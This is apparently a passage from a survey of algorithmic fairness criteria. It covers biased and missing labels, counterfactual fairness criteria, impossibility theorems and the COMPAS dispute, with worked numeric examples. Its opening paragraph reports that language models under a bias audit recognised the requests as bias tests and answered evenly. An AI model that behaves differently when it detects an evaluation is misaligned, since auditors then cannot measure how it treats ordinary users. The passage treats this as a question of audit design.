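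Audits with other designs have produced different results. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five recent models applications for jobs, loans and emergency medical care, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction. When the models ranked four applications that differed only in the name, or only in a hobby, they declared a tie every time. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, they nearly always said it was a test of bias. An audit that makes the comparison this obvious may therefore reveal little about how a model treats ordinary applicants.

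Even a résumé audit requires a choice about what to hold fixed. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) varied pronouns and descriptions as well as names, so that a man might be "decisive" and a woman with the same work history "empathetic". All five models tested estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1% to 3% on average. In a smaller experiment that gave both sexes the same descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. An auditor should hold "empathetic" fixed if it is a fact about the applicant, but doing so hides part of the bias if people tend to describe equally capable women that way because they are women.

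## When the recorded label is biased or incomplete

Résumé audits don't need a label, but TPR parity, FPR parity and equalized odds compare people with the same label. An auditor usually has to use the recorded label, and if it differs from the true label, the auditor compares the wrong people.

### Proxies, biased judgments and missing outcomes

Some labels record something other than the outcome that matters. A court may want to know who will commit another crime, but it has data only on arrests. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, cite evidence that police arrest Black Americans at a higher rate than white Americans for the same crime. Arrest records can then show a racial difference in reoffending where none exists. A hospital that uses medical costs to measure illness has a similar problem, because people who struggle to get care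 can be very ill and still have low medical costs. In both cases the records may be accurate, and the error comes from using arrests to measure crime or costs to measure illness.

Other labels record somebody's opinion. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) gives the example of a program that learns to score résumés from a hiring manager's past scores. If the manager marked down one group, a program that predicts those scores perfectly will mark it down too. It will also satisfy equalized odds in any test that uses the manager's scores as the label. Collecting more scores from the same manager would not remove the bias.

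A label can also be missing. A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, a problem called selective labels. Suppose the bank in the two-group example tests a new classifier on its past borrowers, who include 480 of the 600 qualified applicants in group 1 and 240 of the 300 in group 2. The classifier accepts 90% of these qualified borrowers in each group, so it appears to satisfy TPR parity. But among the qualified applicants the bank turned away, it accepts 84 of 120 in group 1 and 18 of 60 in group 2. Its TPR among all qualified applicants is therefore 86% in group 1 and 78% in group 2, even though every label in the bank's data is correct.

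Adjusting the classifier on the same data does not solve this. Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou found that such corrections fail to produce parity when past decisions have screened people out of the data, according to *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019). The bank could learn more by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, but some of them would default.

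### Equal recorded rates, unequal actual rates

Wrong labels can completely hide a gap between groups. The original loan classifier accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified applicants in both groups. Suppose that these figures come from the bank's records, and that 100 of the 700 members of group 2 labeled "unqualified" would in fact repay. The classifier accepts 20 of these 100, the same rate as for everyone else with that label.

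| Group 2 | Using recorded labels | Using true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, accepted | 240 of 300 | 260 of 400 |
| Unqualified, accepted | 140 of 700 | 120 of 600 |
| Base rate | 30% | 40% |
| Selection rate | 38% | 38% |
| TPR | 80% | 65% |
| FPR | 20% | 20% |
| PPV | 63.2% | 68.4% |

If group 1's records are accurate, a qualified applicant has an 80% chance of getting a loan in group 1 and a 65% chance in group 2, but the bank's audit would show no difference between the groups.

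Which rates are wrong depends on which applicants are mislabelled. Suppose the classifier instead accepts 80 of the 100 mislabelled applicants and 60 of the 600 who are really unqualified. The TPR is then 80%, as recorded, but the FPR is 10%, half the recorded figure. The bank's records are the same in both cases, with 240 acceptances out of 300 and 140 out of 700, so the bank cannot calculate from them which case is real.

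The 80% figure is plausible if clerks made mistakes at random, because the mislabelled applicants would then resemble other qualified people. The 20% figure is plausible if the mislabelled applicants have something in common, such as being paid in cash, and the classifier learned from the same faulty labels to reject people like them.

### Two assumptions about the data

Without the true labels, an auditor has to assume something about how the data relate to them. Sorelle Friedler and colleagues named two common assumptions in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016). The first, "what you see is what you get", is that the data are accurate. The second, "we're all equal", is that groups are nearly alike in the qualities that matter, so any large difference between groups in the data is a distortion.

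In college admissions, "what you see is what you get" means that some combination of grades and SAT scores correctly ranks applicants by ability. Someone who assumes "we're all equal" would attribute a gap in SAT scores between groups to the test. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* cites research suggesting that the test's verbal questions work differently for African American students. "We're all equal" can also be a moral position, under which a college would treat groups as equal even if they differed in achievement. This position resembles the argument from unjust "life's bias".

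Yeom and Tschantz work out which criterion suits each assumption. They start from a fault they call disparity amplification, in which the gap in selection rates exceeds the gap in true base rates. They say an assumption supports a criterion if, whenever the assumption is true, every classifier that satisfies the criterion avoids amplification and every perfect classifier satisfies the criterion.

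The assumption "we're all equal" supports statistical parity. If the true base rates are equal across groups, any gap in selection rates is amplification, and statistical parity allows no gap. A perfect classifier also satisfies parity in this case because its selection rates match the base rates, so the objection that parity rules out a perfect classifier does not apply.

"What you see is what you get" supports equalized odds. Under that criterion, the gap in selection rates is (TPR − FPR) times the gap in base rates, so the selection-rate gap can never exceed the base-rate gap. A perfect classifier also satisfies equalized odds if the recorded labels are correct.

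If the labels are biased, equalized odds no longer prevents a classifier from amplifying the difference between the groups' true base rates. The loan classifier's selection rates differ by 18 points, and the recorded base rates differ by 30. If 100 applicants in group 2 are mislabelled, the true base rates differ by 20 points, so there is still no amplification. If 150 are mislabelled, the true difference is 15 points, and the classifier amplifies it while still satisfying equalized odds on the bank's records.

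Avoiding amplification is a fairly weak requirement. The classifier meets it when 100 applicants have the wrong label, even though qualified members of group 2 are much less likely to get a loan than qualified members of group 1. Yeom and Tschantz acknowledge that their test can miss unequal error rates, and that amplifying a difference may be fair if it corrects a historical wrong.

Yeom and Tschantz find that neither assumption supports calibration, because applying a threshold to a calibrated score can create a huge gap in selection rates between groups. Suppose half of each group is qualified. Everyone in group 1 scores 0.5, while 98% of group 2 score 0.51 and the rest, all unqualified, score 0. The score is calibrated, but a threshold between 0.5 and 0.51 selects nobody from group 1 and 98% of group 2. Reuben Binns instead pairs calibration with "what you see is what you get", because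 nobody then receives a worse decision than a less qualified applicant. Both can be right, since Binns is concerned with how a bank ranks individuals, and Yeom and Tschantz with the gap between groups.

Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either assumption is ever exactly true. As a compromise, they suppose that a fraction α of the recorded gap in base rates is real, and they allow a gap in selection rates of up to α times the recorded gap. With 100 mislabelled applicants, α is 20/30, or two-thirds, and the limit is 20 points. Setting α to 0 gives statistical parity, and setting it to 1 gives a weaker requirement than equalized odds. However, the bank cannot calculate α without the true labels.

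### When TPR parity improves accuracy

A fairness criterion normally limits how accurate a classifier can be. But if the data are biased against one group, a classifier that is accurate on those data may be less accurate on the true labels. Blum and Stangl prove that requiring TPR parity can then lead to the classifier that is best on the true labels.

Suppose a bank has data on 3,000 people in group 1 and 1,000 in group 2. Half of each group is qualified. The best possible classifier accepts 80% of the qualified people and 20% of the unqualified people in both groups. The labels for group 1 are correct, but each qualified member of group 2 has a 50% chance of a wrong label. On these data, three classifiers appear to make the following numbers of mistakes:

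| Classifier | Group 1 | Group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 600 | 350 | 950 |
| Best possible in group 1, rejects all of group 2 | 600 | 250 | 850 |
| Rejects everyone | 1,500 | 250 | 1,750 |

A program that minimizes apparent mistakes will reject all of group 2. TPR parity prevents this, because the TPR would be 80% in group 1 and zero in group 2. To reject all of group 2, the program would also have to reject all of group 1, where the labels are correct and the errors would be apparent. It therefore selects the best possible classifier.

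This works because the wrong labels are spread at random among qualified people. Of the 250 members of group 2 still recorded as qualified, the best classifier accepts 200, so its recorded TPR is 80%, the same as in group 1. But its recorded FPR is 40% in group 2 (300 of 750) and 20% in group 1. A bank that required equalized odds would reject the best classifier because of the faulty labels.

Blum and Stangl also consider data that omit some qualified members of group 2 at random. Equalized odds then works, as does TPR parity, but statistical parity does not. For example, if half of each group is qualified and the data omit half of group 2's qualified members, a perfect classifier accepts half of group 1 but only a third of the group 2 members in the data. Blum and Stangl consider statistical parity inadequate for wrong labels too, but it would succeed in the earlier example of wrong labels.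 The best classifier there accepts half of each group, and changing people's labels does not change whom it accepts.

When wrong labels are the only problem, the condition for TPR parity to recover the best classifier is

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

where r is group 2's share of the population, η is the best classifier's error rate, and ν is the chance that a qualified member of group 2 has the wrong label. In the example, r = 0.25, η = 0.2 and ν = 0.5, so the left side is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. The condition is easiest to meet when group 2 is small, because the accurate data on group 1 then have more influence. If group 2 is at most a quarter of the population and the best classifier is wrong less than a third of the time, TPR parity works for any ν below 1, even if the data also omit some people.

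The theorem's other assumptions are more restrictive. The best classifier must accept the same share of each group and make mistakes at random and at the same rate in both, which implies equal base rates. The loan applicants do not meet this condition, since 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 are really qualified. Blum and Stangl accept that equal base rates are unrealistic in some settings, but they point to offences that groups commit at similar rates yet are arrested for at very different rates.

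Labeling errors must also be unrelated to people's features. If a hiring manager marks down only those members of group 2 who attended certain colleges, the recorded TPR can be as misleading as the bank's 80%. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the theorem to any population whose best classifier is robust and already fair. TPR parity can correct for bias in the data, but it cannot produce the best classifier if that classifier has unequal TPRs.

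### The outcome under a fixed decision

Labels can also mislead when an earlier decision changed the outcome. Coston and colleagues describe teachers who use a model to predict which students will fail an exam, so that they can offer them tutoring. Suppose 40 of 100 boys and 40 of 100 girls would fail without tutoring, and the model flags exactly those 80 students. Twenty of the flagged boys then receive tutoring and pass. No girls receive it, because it clashes with their sports practice. In the school's records, the model flagged 20 of the 80 boys who passed, an FPR of 25%, and none of the 60 girls who passed. The model therefore fails FPR parity, although it correctly predicted which students would fail without tutoring.

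Coston and colleagues' remedy is to hold fixed the outcome a person would have had under a chosen baseline decision, usually no intervention. Write Y(0) for that outcome. Their criterion, counterfactual equalized odds, is

Ŷ ⊥ A ∣ Y(0)

The tutoring model satisfies it, since it flags everyone who would fail without a tutor and nobody else.

Nobody can observe how a tutored student would have done without tutoring. Coston and colleagues estimate it from similar students who had no tutor. This requires that everyone had some chance of going without a tutor, and that tutoring one student did not affect another's result. It also requires the data to include everything that influenced both who got a tutor and how they would have done without one. No test can confirm this assumption. If teachers chose students who seemed worried but did not record that they seemed worried, the estimates could be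 wrong.

Equalizing error rates on recorded outcomes can make a risk score less fair. Coston and colleagues simulated 100,000 people in two groups. Help reduced the chance of a bad outcome by 90%, and 71% of one group received it, compared with 40% of the other. They began with a risk score that treated the groups alike given Y(0), the outcome a person would have without help, then adjusted it to equalize the groups' average scores among people with the same recorded outcome.

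| Average risk score among people with | Before: more-helped group | Before: less-helped group | After: more-helped group | After: less-helped group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bad recorded outcome | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| A good recorded outcome | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A bad outcome without help | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| A good outcome without help | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

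After the adjustment, people who needed help scored lower if they belonged to the group that had received less help. An agency that helped the highest-scoring people would therefore have added to the original inequality.

Coston and colleagues also studied more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. The label was whether someone called again about the family within six months. A model trained on the recorded outcomes underestimated the risk to children whom an investigation had helped. If the county had used this model to choose half of the calls for investigation, it would have missed nearly half of the cases in which it later placed a child outside the home. A model that estimated the risk without an investigation would have caught 73% of those cases.

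The choice of outcome also affected the comparison by race. The model that predicted risk without an investigation appeared poorly calibrated when evaluated on the recorded outcomes, because the county was more likely to investigate Black families and investigations reduced later calls. It was well calibrated for both Black and white families when evaluated on estimated outcomes without an investigation, but that result depends on the untestable assumption. The placement figures don't depend on it, though they do assume that social workers placed the right children.

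### The outcomes under both decisions

People who would have the same outcome without an intervention can respond to it differently. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, therefore hold fixed a pair of outcomes. In pretrial detention, Y(0) is whether a person would commit a new crime if released, and Y(1) is whether he or she would commit one if detained. Principal fairness requires that people with the same pair have the same chance of detention in every group. If D is the judge's decision, then

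D ⊥ A ∣ (Y(0), Y(1))

The pair of outcomes divides people into four types. In Imai and Jiang's example, with 500 people in each group, the court detains these numbers:

| Type | New crime if released | New crime if detained | Detained, group 1 | Detained, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Yes | Yes | 120 of 150 | 80 of 100 |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 70 of 140 | 80 of 160 |
| Backlash | No | Yes | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 |
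| Safe | No | No | 30 of 150 | 40 of 200 |

The court satisfies principal fairness because it detains the same share of each type in both groups. It fails equalized odds on the recorded outcomes because, among people who went on to commit a new crime, it had detained 60% of group 1 and 50% of group 2. It also fails counterfactual equalized odds. Among people who would commit a crime if released, it detains 66% of group 1 and 62% of group 2, because a larger share of those in group 1 are dangerous and the court detains dangerous people more often.

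Principal fairness would be the same as counterfactual equalized odds if nobody could commit a crime in detention, because only the preventable and safe types would exist. But Imai and Jiang found in their data that some people do commit crimes in detention. They think the difference between the criteria also matters in lending, where the same loan can affect households' finances differently.

A policy can satisfy principal fairness without being sensible. The court in the example detains 80% of "dangerous" people, whose crimes detention does not prevent, but only 50% of "preventable" people, whose crimes it would prevent. Reversing those figures would prevent more crime and also satisfy the criterion.

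Nobody can observe a person's type, because each person is either released or detained and we see only the outcome that follows. To estimate how common each type is, Imai and Jiang assume that the data include everything relevant that the judge considered. They also assume that detention never causes a crime, which rules out the backlash type. Suppose that 50% of a group would commit a new crime if the court released everyone, and 20% would if it detained everyone. Then 20% of the group are dangerous, 30% are preventable and 50% are safe. If 40% of the group were released and committed no new crime, they must all be safe, so the court released four-fifths of the safe people. An auditor can repeat the calculation for the other group and compare the results. The calculation will be wrong if time in jail makes some people more likely to offend, for example because they lose their jobs.

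*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes how to apply principal fairness to an experiment in which judges received a risk assessment in only some cases. Within each type, researchers measure the largest difference between groups in the judges' decisions. If that difference is smaller when judges receive the assessment, the assessment makes decisions fairer for that type.

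### Intervening on group

Coston and colleagues, like Imai and Jiang, consider what would happen if the decision were different. Ritov and colleagues instead consider what would happen if a person's group were different because, they argue, equalized odds can count a harmless correlation as discrimination.

In their example, an insurer predicts accidents from driving records. Poor drivers have worse records and more accidents, and some of those accidents leave them disabled. Disabled people therefore have worse records on average, even though disability does not affect anyone's record. Suppose 240 of 1,000 drivers are poor drivers with bad records, and the insurer rates exactly those 240 high-risk. Half of them will have an accident next year, compared with 10% of the good drivers. Suppose also that 100 of the 1,000 drivers are disabled, and 60 of those are poor drivers. Among drivers who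 have no accident, the insurer rates 30 of 66 disabled drivers high-risk (an FPR of 45%), compared with 90 of 738 others (12%). But a disabled good driver gets the same rating as any other good driver.

Ritov and colleagues' criterion, equalized counterfactual odds, applies equalized odds to a hypothetical population in which disability is assigned at random. About 24% of each group would then be poor drivers, each group's FPR would be 15%, and the insurer would satisfy the criterion. If disability itself led to worse records, for example because police stopped disabled drivers more often, the gap could remain. The insurer's outputs and the accident records alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, just as they were not enough to distinguish Scenarios I and II. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, conclude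 that the right criterion depends on the case and on the kind of information an algorithm uses.

The names of these criteria are easy to confuse, especially since another, counterfactual fairness, also involves hypothetically changing a person's group. Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed it in 2017.

| Criterion | What it imagines changing | What it holds fixed | What nobody can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
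| Counterfactual equalized odds | The decision | The outcome under a baseline decision | That outcome, for anyone who got a different decision |
| Principal fairness | The decision | The outcomes under both decisions | One of the two outcomes, for everyone |
| Equalized counterfactual odds | The group | The label a person would have in the assigned group | Labels and outputs for people in a group they do not belong to |
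| Counterfactual fairness | The group | The known facts about a person | The output that person would get in another group |

Ritov and colleagues use the example of a church hiring priests to contrast counterfactual fairness with equalized counterfactual odds. The church scores applicants from 0 to 2 for aptitude, gives every non-Christian a 0, and hires anyone who scores at least 1.8. An atheist who would have scored 1.9 as a Christian is rejected because of religion, so the rule fails counterfactual fairness. They think the rule satisfies equalized counterfactual odds, because religion affects the decision only through the score. This makes sense if the score is the true label, meaning that a priest must be Christian to be qualified.

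The example also shows that equalized counterfactual odds does not correct a biased label. A perfect prediction of the label always satisfies this criterion, so a program that reproduced a biased hiring manager's scores would satisfy it too.

Imagining a person in a different group also requires a causal model of everything that group membership affects. Imai and Jiang note that some statisticians doubt whether such a model makes sense for race or sex, since it is hard to say what changing a person's race would involve. Coston and colleagues have a more practical objection. Suppose a girl is likely to fail an exam because her parents and teachers have given her less support than they would have given a boy. She would probably pass if she had always been a boy, so treating her as if she had been one could deny her a tutor.

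## Which criteria can hold together

Even with accurate labels, a bank cannot satisfy every criterion at once if base rates differ between groups, because some of the criteria then contradict each other. The proofs take only a few lines of algebra.

### Statistical parity and equalized odds

A group with base rate p has the selection rate

TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Under equalized odds, the TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, so only p can differ. Subtracting group 2's selection rate from group 1's gives

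gap in selection rates = (TPR − FPR) × (p₁ − p₂)

Statistical parity requires this gap to be zero, so either the base rates are equal or the TPR equals the FPR. If the TPR equals the FPR, qualified and unqualified applicants have the same chance of a loan, and the output carries no information about the label. For the original loan classifier, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, the same 18-point gap as before.

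McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, points out that equalized odds moves selection rates part of the way towards parity, because TPR − FPR lies between 0 and 1 for any classifier that is better than random selection but makes some mistakes. People who oppose statistical parity because they think selection rates should reflect real differences between groups therefore have some reason to oppose equalized odds too.

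Statistical parity can hold together with TPR parity alone, with FPR parity alone, or with equal PPV. Each combination has a drawback, as these examples with the same 2,000 applicants show.

| Combined with statistical parity | Loans to each group | TPR, FPR in group 1 | TPR, FPR in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR parity | 560 | 80%, 20% | 80%, 45.7% |
| FPR parity | 380 | 50%, 20% | 80%, 20% |
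| Equal PPV (80%) | 300 | 40%, 15% | 80%, 8.6% |

With TPR parity, the bank accepts 480 qualified people from group 1 and 240 from group 2, so to accept the same total from each group it must accept 240 more unqualified people from group 2 than from group 1. With FPR parity, it accepts 60 more unqualified people from group 2 than from group 1, and it keeps the totals equal by rejecting half of group 1's qualified applicants.

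With equal PPV, both groups receive the same number of loans and repay the same share of them, so the bank must accept the same number of qualified people from each group. *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) shows that the ratio of the TPRs is then the inverse of the ratio of the base rates. Group 1 has twice the base rate of group 2, so its TPR is half of group 2's and cannot exceed 50%. TPR parity therefore cannot hold as well unless the bank accepts no qualified applicants.

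### Equal PPV and equalized odds

In a group with base rate p, a share TPR × p of the members are true positives and a share FPR × (1 − p) are false positives. The ratio of false to true positives is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and solving for the FPR gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this identity to prove that equal PPV conflicts with equalized odds. If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, their FPRs must be proportional to p/(1 − p), the odds that a member has label 1. These odds are 1.5 in group 1 and 0.43 in group 2, so group 1's FPR must be 3.5 times group 2's. For example, if the TPR and PPV are both 80% in each group, the FPRs are 30% and 8.6%.

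When base rates differ, the identity allows equal PPV and equalized odds together only if there are no false positives. Suppose a bank accepts 80% of the qualified applicants in each group and nobody else. Its PPV is 100% in both groups, and it satisfies equalized odds. Its classifier is not perfect, since it refuses a fifth of the qualified applicants, so the exception is broader than the perfect prediction that Garg and colleagues name. If refusals must also be equally reliable in both groups, the classifier has to be perfect. This bank's refusals are less reliable in group 1, where 23% of the people refused would have repaid, compared with 8% in group 2.

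Equal PPV is compatible with equal FPRs, but the TPRs must then differ by the same factor of 3.5. Even if the bank accepted every qualified applicant in group 2, it could accept only 29% of qualified applicants in group 1.

### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions:

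- Calibration within groups: calibration in the stricter sense, where the score equals the share of people with label 1.
- Balance for the positive class: people with label 1 have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people with label 0 have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions are weaker than equalized odds for scores, because they require only the average scores to match. Even so, a score can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

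The proof starts from the fact that calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. In the loan example, let y be the average score of qualified applicants and x that of unqualified ones. Under the balance conditions, both averages are the same in each group, so

0.6y + 0.4x = 0.6

0.3y + 0.7x = 0.3

Subtracting one equation from the other gives y − x = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every qualified applicant must score 1 and every unqualified applicant 0. The same result holds for any two unequal base rates. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and other solutions exist, including the uninformative one in which everyone's score is the base rate. The proof does not depend on how the scores arise, so it applies to human judges as well as algorithms.

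Calibration within groups also conflicts with equal average scores when base rates differ, because each group's average calibrated score equals its base rate. A calibrated score can still produce statistical parity at a particular threshold. Garg and colleagues describe two groups of 100 people with base rates of 56% and 51%. A threshold of 0.49 on the calibrated scores selects 60 people from each group, while a threshold of 0.55 selects 40 from one and 20 from the other.

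Applying a threshold to a calibrated score can also produce decisions that satisfy equalized odds. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) credits Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar with working out when this is possible. For example, suppose the bank takes the original loan classifier and gives each applicant a score equal to the share of qualified people among those in the same group with the same output. In group 1, accepted applicants score 0.857 and refused applicants score 0.273. In group 2, they score 0.632 and 0.097. These scores are calibrated within each group, and a threshold of 0.5 reproduces the original decisions, which satisfy equalized odds. The theorem still holds because the average score of qualified applicants differs between the groups, at 0.74 in group 1 and 0.52 in group 2.

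### What the proofs imply about COMPAS

Given the base rates in ProPublica's data, COMPAS could have had equal PPVs and equal TPRs for Black and white defendants only if its FPR had been 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, higher mainly because COMPAS also had a higher TPR for Black defendants. The theorem means that COMPAS scores could not have met all three of these conditions: calibration within each race, equal average scores for Black and white reoffenders, and equal average scores for Black and white non-reoffenders.

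Equal FPRs would have answered ProPublica's complaint about false positives, and on their own they are compatible with the similar PPVs that Northpointe cited in its defence. COMPAS could have had the white defendants' FPR and PPV for both races, but its TPR for Black defendants would then have been 32% instead of 72%, so the court would have missed far more of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend.

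*The impossibility of “fairness”* (Miconi, 2017) also compares how many people a test flags with how many have the outcome. Thorndike's 1971 rule for selecting applicants is based on the ratio of these two numbers. The ratio equals TPR/PPV, so any classifier with equal TPRs and equal PPVs across groups would also follow Thorndike's rule. Among Black defendants, COMPAS gave 59% higher-risk scores and 51% reoffended. Among white defendants, the figures were 35% and 39%.

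### Allowing small gaps

Since few people insist on exact equality, it matters how quickly these conflicts fade when a decision-maker tolerates small gaps. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that in each group

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (gap in selection rates + larger of the TPR and FPR gaps) / gap in base rates

If TPR − FPR is 0.6 and base rates are 30 points apart, the gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR must be at least 18 points. Under equalized odds, the selection rates differ by 18 points. The bank could instead accept 62% of the qualified applicants and 2% of the unqualified ones in group 1, if it can predict that well, and leave its decisions for group 2 unchanged. Both groups would then have a selection rate of 38%, but their TPRs would differ by 18 points, and so would their FPRs. If the bank tolerates a gap of at most five points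 in each rate, TPR − FPR cannot exceed 0.33.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can nearly satisfy their three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. Their theorem does not specify how near these must be at a tolerance that a bank or court might choose. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) studied practical tolerances for the TPR, FPR and PPV together. They counted the combinations of rates that are arithmetically possible for two groups, and found many in which the groups differed by no more than five percentage points on each of the three measures when their base rates differed by less than 20 points.

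They also examined 16 prediction tasks in five real data sets. For each task, they asked whether anyone could select a given share of the people and keep the three gaps small, with at least 30% of the selections mistaken. Some of the results were:

| Task and groups | Base rates | Shares of people for which a solution exists |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in New York, men and women | 48.7%, 44.3% | All |
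| Ukrainian maths exam, rural and urban | 39.9%, 28.1% | 5% to 90% |
| Ukrainian language exam, men and women | 10.7%, 4.3% | None |
| German exam in Ukraine, rural and urban | 27.0%, 8.6% | None |
| Diabetes in Bangladesh, women and men | 90.1%, 44.8% | 5% to 10% |

The language exam is the harder case, even though its base rates are only six points apart, compared with 12 for the maths exam. This is because Chouldechova's identity depends on the ratio of the groups' odds, which is 2.7 for language and 1.7 for maths.

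These results have two limitations. Bell and colleagues' search used the true labels, so it shows that a suitable selection exists, but not that a classifier could find it using information available beforehand. A fixed tolerance is also easy to meet when few people are selected. Suppose a bank lends to 60 people in group 1 and 30 in group 2, and 80% of each repay. The TPR is 8% in both groups, and the FPRs are 3% and 0.9%. The FPRs differ by only about two points, but an unqualified applicant in group 1 is 3.5 times as likely to get a loan as one in group 2.

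The point about tolerance affects how one should judge COMPAS. With the base rates in Broward County, a classifier could have kept all three gaps to about five points, with TPRs of 50% for Black defendants and 55% for white defendants, FPRs of 30% and 25%, and PPVs of 64% and 59%. A court would have needed a different cut-off for each race and would probably have lost some accuracy. But COMPAS's 21-point gap in FPRs was not mathematically inevitable. Miconi warns against treating every observed bias as a mathematical artefact and using the theorems as "a cover for obvious injustices".

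### The largest compatible sets

Defrance and De Bie (2025), in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, worked out which criteria can hold together exactly when base rates differ. They considered statistical parity, TPR parity, FPR parity, equal PPV and three others:

- Equal accuracy: the same share of correct outputs in each group.
- Equal false omission rates: the same share of qualified people among those refused.
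- Treatment equality: the same ratio of false negatives to false positives.

Any two of the seven are compatible. Of the 35 possible sets of three, only five are, and no set of four is. Seven of the compatible pairs cannot take a third member, which makes 12 maximal sets in all. The five sets of three look like this in the loan population:

| Compatible set | TPR, FPR in group 1 | TPR, FPR in group 2 |
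|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity, TPR parity, FPR parity | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| TPR parity, FPR parity, equal accuracy | 80%, 20% | 80%, 20% |
| TPR parity, equal PPV, treatment equality | 80%, 30% | 80%, 8.6% |
| FPR parity, equal false omission rates, treatment equality | 86.7%, 20% | 53.3%, 20% |
| Equal PPV, equal false omission rates, equal accuracy | 88.9%, 33.3% | 44.4%, 4.8% |

The classifier in the top row is a lottery. Defrance and De Bie call a set of criteria possible if the cells of the confusion tables can still vary, even if the resulting classifier is useless, and they acknowledge that this one is essentially random. The next row shows the original loan classifier, which gets 80% of decisions right in both groups. Its accuracy is the same in both groups only because its false positive rate equals its false negative rate. If it accepted 80% of qualified applicants and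 10% of unqualified ones, its accuracy would be 84% in group 1 and 87% in group 2.

Satisfying a maximal set of criteria does not prove that a classifier is fair. Matsui Smola and Smola show that no finite list of criteria can prove this, at least if fairness means that no comparison of group averages reveals a difference. If the groups' features differ at all, some function of those features has a different average in each group, no matter how many other functions have equal averages. This holds even when base rates are equal. But the remaining difference may be one that nobody has reason to care about, such as how many applicants own a bicycle, so the result is more about statistical tests than about fairness.

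### A weaker form of calibration

Another approach is to weaken one of the conflicting criteria. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, keep equalized odds and look for a part of calibration that is compatible with it. Several obvious candidates fail. One requires only that average scores exceed base rates by the same amount in each group. The proof for scores still works, because the difference between the groups' average scores must still equal the difference between their base rates.

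A proposed criterion, "Spanning", requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores that its members receive. It rules out scores that are too high for a whole group, such as when every member receives at least 0.5 but only 40% reoffend. Calibration implies Spanning, but Spanning does not conflict with equalized odds.

The loan classifier shows how much weaker Spanning is than calibration. If everyone it accepts has a score of 0.7 and everyone it refuses has a score of 0.2, the scores satisfy both equalized odds and Spanning, since the groups' base rates of 60% and 30% lie between the two scores. But the PPVs are 86% and 63%, so a banker would have a reason to treat a score of 0.7 differently depending on group.

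Nielsen and Stewart offer Spanning only as a necessary condition, to be used with others. They argue that nobody can guarantee both Spanning and equalized odds without knowing the labels. In a large population, though, assigning each person a score of 0 or 1 by coin toss would come very close to guaranteeing both.

### A dilemma, or too many requirements

Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that, outside the exceptional cases, people will always have natural grounds for calling a risk score biased. If each criterion protects people from a genuine wrong, using an imperfect score must wrong somebody. The score's designer is then like someone who can keep only one of two promises. Keeping the more important one may be right, but the person to whom the other was made still has a complaint.

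The same theorem can instead be a reason to think that some of the criteria were never requirements. Hedden argues that only calibration may be necessary for fairness, which would remove the conflict. Nielsen and Stewart also remove it, but by assuming that equalized odds is necessary. Like Viganò and colleagues, they doubt that Hedden's coins are a good model for predictions about people. The theorem cannot settle this disagreement because it shows only that the criteria are inconsistent when base rates differ, not which one to give up.

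A bank can always satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds by drawing lots, so "dilemma" is too strong a word for the conflict between them. Someone can consistently regard both as absolute requirements, but then has to conclude that the bank should not use predictions to choose borrowers, which is a serious drawback.

Many people who care about several criteria treat none of them as absolute. If Fleisher is right that the criteria are only evidence of fairness, a conflict between them is no more puzzling than a conflict between other pieces of evidence. Miconi suggests that equal PPV reflects the judge's point of view and equalized odds the defendant's. Both can matter without either criterion being a strict requirement. Matsui Smola and Smola describe unfairness as a budget that designers must allocate, with equal error rates perhaps mattering most in criminal justice and equal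 selection rates in hiring. Their advice assumes that a gap in each criterion is at least somewhat unfair, which Hedden disputes.

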